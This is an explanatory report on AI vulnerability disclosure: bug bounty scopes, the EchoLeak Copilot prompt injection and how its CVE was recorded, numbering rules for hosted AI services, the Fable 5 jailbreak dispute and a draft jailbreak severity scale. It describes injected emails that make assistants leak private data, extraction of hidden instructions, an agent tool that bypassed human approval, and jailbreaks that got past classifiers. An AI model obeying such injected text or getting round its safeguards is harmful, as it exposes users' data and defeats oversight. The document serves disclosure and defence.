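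Google pays a basic reward of up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that leak sensitive data. It directs reports of content problems to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need for diagnosis and retraining. This is a sensible way to handle the reproducibility problem, although it gives outside researchers less reason to spend a week on a report.

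Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities by what they let an attacker do. Microsoft (2023) introduced its severity table to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to act, such as by clicking a link, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft calls an injection that only influences the output a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Extracting an application's hidden instructions is out of scope, even in cases that Google's 2023 rules would have accepted.

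Microsoft gives priority to fixing problems graded Critical or Important, and under its December 2024 rules, the bounty for its Copilot assistant paid only for those two grades. Microsoft also required the finder to reproduce the problem on the latest version of the product. Because a vendor can change its model at any time, a valid finding may stop qualifying before anyone at the company has looked at it.

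OpenAI has two bounty programmes. Its security bounty has rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The original rules, which TechTarget quoted, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty for problems that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

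OpenAI's public safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks, though the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition is hard for outsiders to meet because they can't see how OpenAI trained the model or what its filters do.

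A stated threshold is better than a requirement that behaviour be "consistent", because a finder can test against it before writing the report. However, OpenAI's announcement does not specify the number of attempts. If a tester makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack that works half the time will fail the check about 38% of the time. A hundred attempts would give a much better estimate of the attack's success rate, and the finder could include the full count in the report.

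Google and Microsoft also refuse to pay for problems they already know about. This is normal, because bounties exist to buy new information. A researcher may therefore learn from a rejection that the vendor already knew of a weakness, but the application developers and users exposed to it do not find out.

### The same injection under two policies

Suppose a researcher finds that a hostile email can take control of an assistant when a user asks it to summarise her inbox. In one version, the email makes the assistant tell her that a meeting is cancelled when it isn't. In the other, the same technique makes the assistant send one of her private messages to the attacker. The table applies Microsoft's 2024 rules and OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty to both versions, as if each company had made the assistant.

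| What the injection does | Microsoft | OpenAI's safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies the summary | Content-related issue, outside the Copilot bounty | Outside the listed injection category unless the false summary counts as a harmful action; otherwise possible only case by case |
| Leaks a message in 60% of attempts | Critical or Important | In scope |
| Leaks a message in 30% of attempts | Critical or Important, if staff can reproduce it | Below the 50% threshold |

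Microsoft's choice between Critical and Important depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, so a low success rate might still affect the grade. At OpenAI, the leak that works 30% of the time might qualify for the security bounty instead, because private data left the mailbox and the two teams can pass reports to each other.

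The 50% threshold selects attacks that staff can check, which aren't necessarily the ones that do the most damage. An attacker who sends the 30% version to 10,000 users of the assistant can expect about 3,000 leaks, while the 60% version sent to 1,000 users would produce about 600.

Because it separates content from data, Microsoft's table can also rank the smaller harm as more serious. The false summary might give the user a new bank account number for an invoice, and she could lose thousands of pounds. The table would still rank the leaked message as more serious, even if it were only an invitation to lunch.

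## EchoLeak and the public vulnerability record

When a vendor fixes a reported flaw, its customers learn of it only if someone publishes an account. For ordinary software, that account usually includes an entry in the CVE catalogue. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has such an entry. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats, and it runs on Microsoft's servers. The catalogue developed around software that customers install themselves, so EchoLeak is a good test of how much customers of a hosted assistant can learn from the catalogue.

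### The flaw and its timeline

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). An attacker could email someone at a company that used Copilot and obtain data that Copilot was working with. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists chat histories, documents and SharePoint files among the data at risk. The victim didn't have to click on anything, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports Aim Security's claim that this was the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI product.

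| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 |
| May 2025 | Microsoft fixes the flaw on its servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record, and Aim publishes its findings |
| 10 July 2025 | The US National Vulnerability Database adds its own, lower severity score |

The embargo lasted at least 131 days, nearly three times the 45 days that CERT/CC plans for by default. Microsoft had a good reason to keep the details private until May, because customers couldn't install a fix themselves and attackers could have used the information at once. But a law firm with very sensitive files might have preferred to switch Copilot off for those months if it had been told about the vulnerability.

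Microsoft states in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users don't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. Field Effect also reported no evidence of real-world attacks. Microsoft holds the server logs, so it is in the best position to know, but it doesn't explain in the advisory what it searched for or how far back it looked.

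The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He argues that such attacks become possible when a system can access private data, is exposed to hostile content and has some way of sending data out. Customers can check other products for the same combination.

### How a CVE record is made

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE number. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). They include software companies such as Microsoft, open-source projects, bug bounty providers, national response teams and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

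The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since August 2026, set the current procedure. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root directs another authority to assign the number.

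When a supplier refuses to number a vulnerability that is still private, the finder's next step depends on the reason. If the supplier denies that the vulnerability exists, the finder has to open a dispute. If the supplier accepts that it exists but chooses not to number it, the finder can ask an authority of last resort to do so. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) required a dispute in both cases. The 2026 rules also take the right of first refusal away from any authority that accepts requests only under terms that restrict assigning numbers or publishing records. Both changes make it harder for a supplier to keep an acknowledged flaw out of the catalogue.

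A record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. It should also identify the affected and fixed versions. A severity score isn't required, but many authorities add one.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the full EchoLeak record. Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence, as command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The version field holds only a dash. A tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service. The 2024 rules require this tag when customers can't run any of the affected products themselves. The original record linked only to Microsoft's advisory, and CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the link to Aim's account was added on 4 August, almost two months later.

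ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that professionals use CVE records to coordinate their work on a vulnerability. A record's title alone may not identify the vulnerability. In May 2026 Microsoft published a record for another Copilot flaw under the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", the same title as the EchoLeak record. Anyone who asks a supplier about either flaw therefore needs its CVE number to identify it.

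Security teams also use software to compare the records with an inventory of what the company has installed. The team then decides which matches to fix first, often starting with those that have the highest severity scores.

### How the severity score works

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (High). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which a formula computes the score from the scorer's answers to eight questions.

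Four of the questions are about how easy the attack is. The two scorers agreed that it worked over a network and needed no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim. These are the worst possible answers and give the maximum exploitability score of 3.9.

The other four questions concern the damage. Both scorers rated the loss of confidentiality as high. The database recorded no other damage, so its impact score is 0.56 (the weight for a high loss) × 6.42, or 3.6. Adding the exploitability score of 3.9 gives an overall score of 7.5.

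Microsoft answered two of the damage questions differently. It judged that an attacker could also alter something, which counts as a small loss of integrity, and that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, which is called a change of scope. A change of scope requires a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08. Microsoft's impact score is 4.7, and (4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08 comes to 9.3. The change of scope alone would have raised the database's 7.5 to 8.6, and the small loss of integrity accounts for the rest.

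Neither scorer gives reasons in the record. Microsoft could argue that the weakness was in Copilot while the stolen data belonged to other services, such as SharePoint. The database's scorer could reply that a customer buys all of these as one system. The difference in ratings matters to a company that requires its staff to deal with Critical vulnerabilities within a week and High ones within a month, although EchoLeak required no action from staff under either rating.

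The CVSS score also doesn't record how often a prompt attack succeeds. The closest measure, attack complexity, can only be "low" or "high", so an injection that works on almost every attempt may get the same score as one that works on half of them. The base score doesn't change after a fix either, though CVSS allows an optional adjustment. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the advisory for the second Copilot flaw, uses it to lower the score from 7.5 to 6.5 because an official fix exists and nobody has shown a working exploit. A 6.5 still looks like a problem that needs attention, although by then, if Microsoft is right, the flaw no longer existed on any server.

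Teams that use other measures face the same difficulty. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, GCVE showed an EPSS estimate of about 7% for the flaw, higher than the estimates for 94% of scored vulnerabilities.

### What a customer can do with the record

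GitLab sells a platform for storing and reviewing code, and many customers run it on their own servers. In July 2026 it published CVE-2026-15077, which describes a flaw in its AI-assisted code review that could let a logged-in user read information from projects they had no permission to view. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes the record.

| | GitLab (CVE-2026-15077) | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) |
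|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical (Microsoft); 7.5, High (National Vulnerability Database) |
| Affected versions | 19.1 before 19.1.3, and 19.2 before 19.2.1 | None given |
| What the customer should do | Upgrade | Nothing |
| How the customer can confirm the fix | Check the installed version | Trust Microsoft |

A team running GitLab 19.2.0 can see from the record that it is exposed, and can confirm after upgrading that it has the fixed version, though it still has to trust GitLab that the fix works. A Copilot customer has no version number to check against the record. The customer could try a harmless form of the attack, but a failed attempt proves little because the same input can give different results.

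The scores also put the two tasks in the wrong order. A team that works in order of severity would start with EchoLeak, which it can do nothing about, and might postpone the GitLab upgrade.

The version number in a vulnerability record doesn't always show whether a customer is affected. A March 2026 record for Millie, a chatbot from the company 1millionbot, lists version 3.6.0 as affected but also says the problem was fixed in version 3.6.0. A customer using that version has to ask the vendor which is right.

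The CVE rules let a supplier identify an affected product by dates, which could replace the version number for hosted products. Microsoft could have recorded the day Copilot became vulnerable and the day in May when the fix reached all customers. Suppose a law firm connected Copilot to its files in March 2025 and worked on a confidential merger in April. With those dates, the firm would know that the merger papers had been at risk and could search its mail logs from that period. "No action required" is correct about installing the fix, but it omits this check.

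### The category for prompt injection

Each record should also give a CWE number for the type of weakness. CWE-1427 covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the definition and a note on when to use this CWE number.

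According to the note, another category may fit better if the main problem is an indirect injection or a jailbreak. This is because CWE classifies root causes. If a mail assistant follows instructions in a stranger's message, the root cause may be that the developer let it both read untrusted content and send mail, even if the prompt carefully separated that content from the developer's instructions. In a jailbreak, the model may correctly identify which text came from the user and still fail to refuse. The note does not name the categories to use instead.

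CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427 on 17 November 2026, a very low number for the weakness that OWASP ranks first. The category misses some of the best-known cases, including EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak under CWE-77 (command injection), the parent category of CWE-1427. Microsoft's record now uses CWE-74, a still broader category for injection of all kinds. Microsoft chose CWE-138, which concerns special characters and similar elements in input, for the second Copilot flaw.

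This could help explain why prompt injection ranks low in OWASP's incident count, since the people classifying incidents may have labeled injections by their results. EchoLeak fits that explanation because its title describes it as "information disclosure" and its category doesn't mention language models. One case can't show how common this is, but a count of prompt injections by category will probably miss some.

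The records that do use CWE-1427 otherwise have little in common. One from August 2026 covers a tool for Amazon's Strands agents that could let an attacker run commands on the agent's computer without the human approval the tool was supposed to require. Amazon scored it 8.8 and told users to upgrade. A November record covers an assistant in a monitoring product called REMS, which a logged-in user could get to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the record's number, scored it 4.3. Microsoft's 2024 rules put the same kind of report out of scope, so whether such a flaw enters the public record can depend on which authority handles the report.

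### ZombieAgent and the Claude.ai flaws

In December 2025 OpenAI fixed a ChatGPT flaw known as ZombieAgent but did not publicly explain how. Users therefore can't judge whether OpenAI closed the route that the attack depended on or only set its systems to detect one form of the attack, in which case a reworded version might work.

A CVE number wouldn't necessarily answer that question, and Microsoft's record for EchoLeak doesn't explain the fix either. But ZombieAgent's users could reasonably ask for a permanent entry like EchoLeak's, with a date, a severity score and a statement on whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

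The Claude.ai case is different because its users had a decision to make. In March 2026 researchers published flaws in Claude.ai, Anthropic's hosted chatbot, while two of the fixes were still pending. A company that used Claude.ai for confidential work could have limited what its staff put into the chatbot until the fixes arrived, but it would have needed to know when they did. The CVE rules suit this situation fairly well because they recommend numbering a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available and updating the record once there is one. Customers could then watch a single page instead of searching for news.

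Anthropic was not yet a numbering authority at the time. A supplier without a numbering authority usually gets a vulnerability number from the authority of last resort, which MITRE runs. MITRE (2026) says its role is to cover vulnerabilities that would otherwise go unaddressed, but also reports that AI has made 2026 a difficult year for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic number their own flaws

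OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns them to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves. It generally does not reserve numbers for server-side issues, and it treats jailbreaks and hallucinations as out of scope. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so a flaw such as ZombieAgent would normally get no number from OpenAI, whereas Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak.

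The CVE rules forbid an authority from refusing to assign a number solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. OpenAI could answer that it refuses because users have nothing to install, but the rules also recommend a number whenever outsiders need to act or assess their own risk, and a leak from a hosted assistant can easily require them to assess their risk. Once the flaw is public, a finder who disagrees with OpenAI has a way around the policy, because an authority that documents in advance that it won't assign a number has used its right of first refusal, and the decision passes to a Root. It is somewhat unclear whether OpenAI's policy counts as such a refusal, because it includes the word "generally".

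Anthropic's status is less clear. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the company became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, speakers at two security conferences a few days later described a narrower role, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary status to number vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software.

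That temporary status comes from a six-month trial described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. A participating company assigns CVE numbers to flaws that its AI finds in other suppliers' products, after a human has validated them. It may not number a flaw if the supplier is also a numbering authority. The trial does not cover flaws in the company's own models. Callahan's headline is about vulnerability discovery, so the July designation may be connected with the trial. Customers will have better evidence once Anthropic publishes, or declines to publish, a record for a flaw in Claude.

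### Should hosted flaws have numbers?

The main argument against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services is that the catalogue already has more entries than people can handle. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA described a response team with 360 to 400 cases open at a time. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE programme's board, said she did not think the programme could keep up. Thousands of security teams have to review each record for a hosted flaw and then close it without doing anything. Other suppliers may have to respond too. Red Hat, which doesn't make Copilot, has a machine-readable notice stating that EchoLeak doesn't affect its product.

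Much of this work is avoidable. The hosted-service tag lets a team's software list these records separately from the upgrades that staff have to install. The tag doesn't reduce the work of writing and checking the records, but that work falls mostly on the vendor whose product had the flaw.

Microsoft says it numbers the Copilot flaws for transparency. The second flaw is the better example of this, because a Microsoft employee found it and it was not public when the company published the advisory. Without the record, customers would probably never have heard of it. OpenAI's policy covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so even if it included server-side issues, it could leave out a similar discovery by OpenAI's own staff.

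The difference between the two policies can mislead buyers. Someone who searches the catalogue before choosing an assistant will find several entries for Copilot and perhaps none for a competitor whose flaws were just as bad. Publishing more records makes a vendor look less safe, which gives every vendor a reason to publish fewer. Buyers can partly correct for this by reading each vendor's numbering policy before counting its records, but few will. A common numbering rule for hosted products would remove the disadvantage of publishing more.

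The recommendation about risk assessment would be a sensible basis for deciding which flaws in hosted services need a number. If a flaw could have exposed a customer's data or let someone act in the customer's name, the customer has a risk to assess, and the vendor should number the flaw and publish the dates of exposure. EchoLeak clearly meets this criterion. A number would add little if the vendor fixed a weakness that could not have affected customers.

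### Numbers for flaws in the model itself

A CVE number and a severity score are both harder to justify when the weakness is in how a model behaves. The CVE rules define a vulnerability by its negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by the violation of a security policy. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice may have no such impact on the system that runs the model. If a scorer rates all three impacts as "none", the CVSS score is 0, however dangerous the advice. Another scorer might treat the forbidden answer as confidential information and reach a high score. INCIBE took a similar approach to a flaw in the Millie chatbot that let users obtain answers its training was meant to restrict. It scored the flaw 8.7 for a high loss of confidentiality. Jailbreaks need a severity scale that measures harm to people outside the system.

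The rules also advise against assigning a number to a method that gets past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. The passage does not mention jailbreaks, but a vendor could fairly apply it to a filter that catches most dangerous requests and misses some. Without such a limit, each new wording that passed the filter might qualify for its own number. But an authority that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning a number, so a universal jailbreak could still get one.

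When many companies build products on one model, the authority also has to decide how many numbers to assign. Suppose 200 companies sell mail assistants that use the same rented model, and an injection works on all of them. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the rules depend on whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product known to be vulnerable gets its own number. If not, a single number covers them all.

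David C's account of prompt injection could support giving one number to the model or a separate number to each vulnerable assistant. If a model is inherently confusable, there may be no secure way to use it, and one number is enough. But an assistant that can't send mail while it reads a stranger's message uses the model securely enough to stop this attack, which supports numbering the vulnerable assistants separately. Separate numbers are more useful to customers because a hospital could look up the product it bought. If only the model had a number, the hospital would first have to find out which model its assistant uses, and the vendor may not say.

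## The Fable 5 jailbreak and a severity scale for jailbreaks

Conventional severity scores fit jailbreaks badly. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no agreed alternative to those scores. The public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for more than two weeks.

Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with much stronger safeguards. The most important safeguards here are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and stop the model from answering when either looks dangerous.

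### From release to redeployment

Most of the dates below come from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The account of events leading up to the order comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources. Times are US Eastern.

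| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials had known the date in advance. Anthropic tells the public that some jailbreaks will probably get through |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls the administration about a jailbreak its researchers found | Senior officials hear of it from Amazon. At least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
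| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | Anthropic learns that the government is worried |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic hears of a "national security threat" but gets no details, according to a source there |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive | The letter gives no specifics about the threat |
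| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement tells customers about the order and disputes the reason for it |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations | |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic describes the Amazon report and a new safeguard |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

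The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic knew about the technique but not why officials thought it so dangerous. Axios does not report whether Amazon took the first step in coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic before it called the administration. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

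Customers learned from the statement that Anthropic's other models would keep working, that the government's concern seemed to be a jailbreak, and that Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding, but not when the model would return. The jailbreak posed little direct danger to most of them, because it didn't expose their data. The sudden loss of the model did hurt them, and a general warning that jailbreaks would happen had given them little reason to plan for it. They had also already accepted 30-day retention of their data with Fable 5, which Anthropic required so that it could study and stop jailbreaks.

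### The separate claim by Pliny the Liberator

Another jailbreak claim was already public. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had bypassed its restrictions and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots and what they said were the model's hidden instructions.

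Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but that the classifiers guarding against the worst risks operate separately from the model. A review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed those classifiers to produce dangerous content.

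Outsiders could check very little of this, because the usage records belong to Anthropic. The screenshots are also weak evidence. When a request to Fable 5 involves a sensitive area, the product falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot may show that model's answer.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June, Anthropic was using the term more broadly, to include "minor" jailbreaks that unlock nothing dangerous. Pliny's examples might well be jailbreaks in this broader sense.

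The two cases were easy to confuse. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, and a commenter on the post credited Pliny. But the export controls followed the Amazon report.

### How serious was the Amazon finding?

On 12 June Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

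Anthropic's account of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had by then tested other models on the same tasks. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

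Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and write a test to confirm the fix. Anthropic does accept that the researchers bypassed a safeguard, but only what it calls the safety margin, a set of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

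The exploit code makes this less clear, because Anthropic's rules, published a few days later, list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. A short program that triggers a bug can be a defender's test or an attacker's starting point, so it could reasonably go in either category. The best evidence on Anthropic's side is the comparison with weaker models, which doesn't depend on how the code is classified.

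Officials have said much less publicly about their case. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, quotes the administration as describing the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

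That remark may explain why Anthropic's comparison failed to persuade officials. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report, while officials seem to have worried about what else the model might do once a safeguard had failed. This worry is reasonable, because Amazon's researchers showed what they had obtained within a couple of days of the release, and somebody with more time might have obtained more. But the government has published no evidence that the technique could produce anything worse.

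The public had to judge the dispute mostly from descriptions. In mid-June these came from Anthropic, an expert who had received the report from Anthropic, and unnamed officials. At the end of the month Anthropic added its test results and said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view has some weight because it is a government body, but here it is reported by Anthropic, which benefits from it.

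Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, says CAISI verified that figure, but Anthropic does not claim this. The figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a substantially different one.

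The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, so a blocked user may still get much the same answer. If Anthropic is right about the finding, this is harmless, but the fix then mainly inconveniences defenders.

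Anthropic's broader objection was that a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop every company from releasing new ones. Its premise, that every model has such jailbreaks, is well supported. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. (Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal one.) Resilient Cyber also describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining prompts are to find or how much harm they allow. So a government that wants to withdraw only the dangerous models needs a way to grade jailbreaks.

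### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The post also lists what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
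| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

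The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if many of the outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
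- **Breadth of capability gain** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

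If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The scorer may then raise that level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a near-term mitigation and a dangerous combination with other known jailbreaks.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example from Anthropic for each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example drawn from common tutorials would be CJS-0.

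The Amazon finding would apparently be CJS-0 too. If weaker models can produce everything in the report, the capability gain is 0 and the other criteria don't matter. Officials who disagreed would have to point to an output that weaker models couldn't produce. That would give both sides a question they could test, which they lacked on 12 June.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different points in time to find the vulnerability.

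Suppose this happens in December 2021 and, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model can find the vulnerability. The capability gain is high. But breadth is 0 if the technique finds only this vulnerability, and discoverability is 0 if the researcher reports it confidentially. The total could then look modest for one of the worst software vulnerabilities in years. The draft lets the scorer raise the level at their discretion, and one of the reasons it lists is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

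If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects that vulnerability. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even if the prompt is widely available online and works on the first try. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is that attackers now have other ways to find the vulnerability.

The result also depends on which task the scorer grades. The day after Log4Shell became public, a model that found the vulnerability would have given an attacker nothing new, but one that turned the public description into a working exploit might have helped a great deal, because many servers were still unpatched. Anthropic gives a similar reason for blocking automatic exploit generation, even for public vulnerabilities.

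### Objections to the scale

The moving baseline is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because taking one offline achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from ten other products. It works less well for tracking danger over time. Suppose a jailbreak is rated CJS-3 in March. If a competitor releases a model by December that gives the same help freely, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 even though nobody has fixed it.

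Scores can also miss gradual gains by attackers. If each new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last, each jailbreak may score low against the models already on sale, even though the gains add up to a lot over two years. Scorers could reduce this problem by publishing the date of each score and the tools they compared, and by keeping a second score against a fixed baseline, but the draft includes neither measure.

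Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers AI flaws more broadly. (The article's author discloses that he is one of its founding members.) Anthropic's rule against lowering a score limits only later changes. The developer still chooses which models to compare, and a capability gain of 0 ends the process at once. Software vendors also routinely score their own vulnerabilities, but for EchoLeak the National Vulnerability Database published its own score alongside Microsoft's. A second scorer is even more important for jailbreaks, because the developer may lose its whole product if the score is high.

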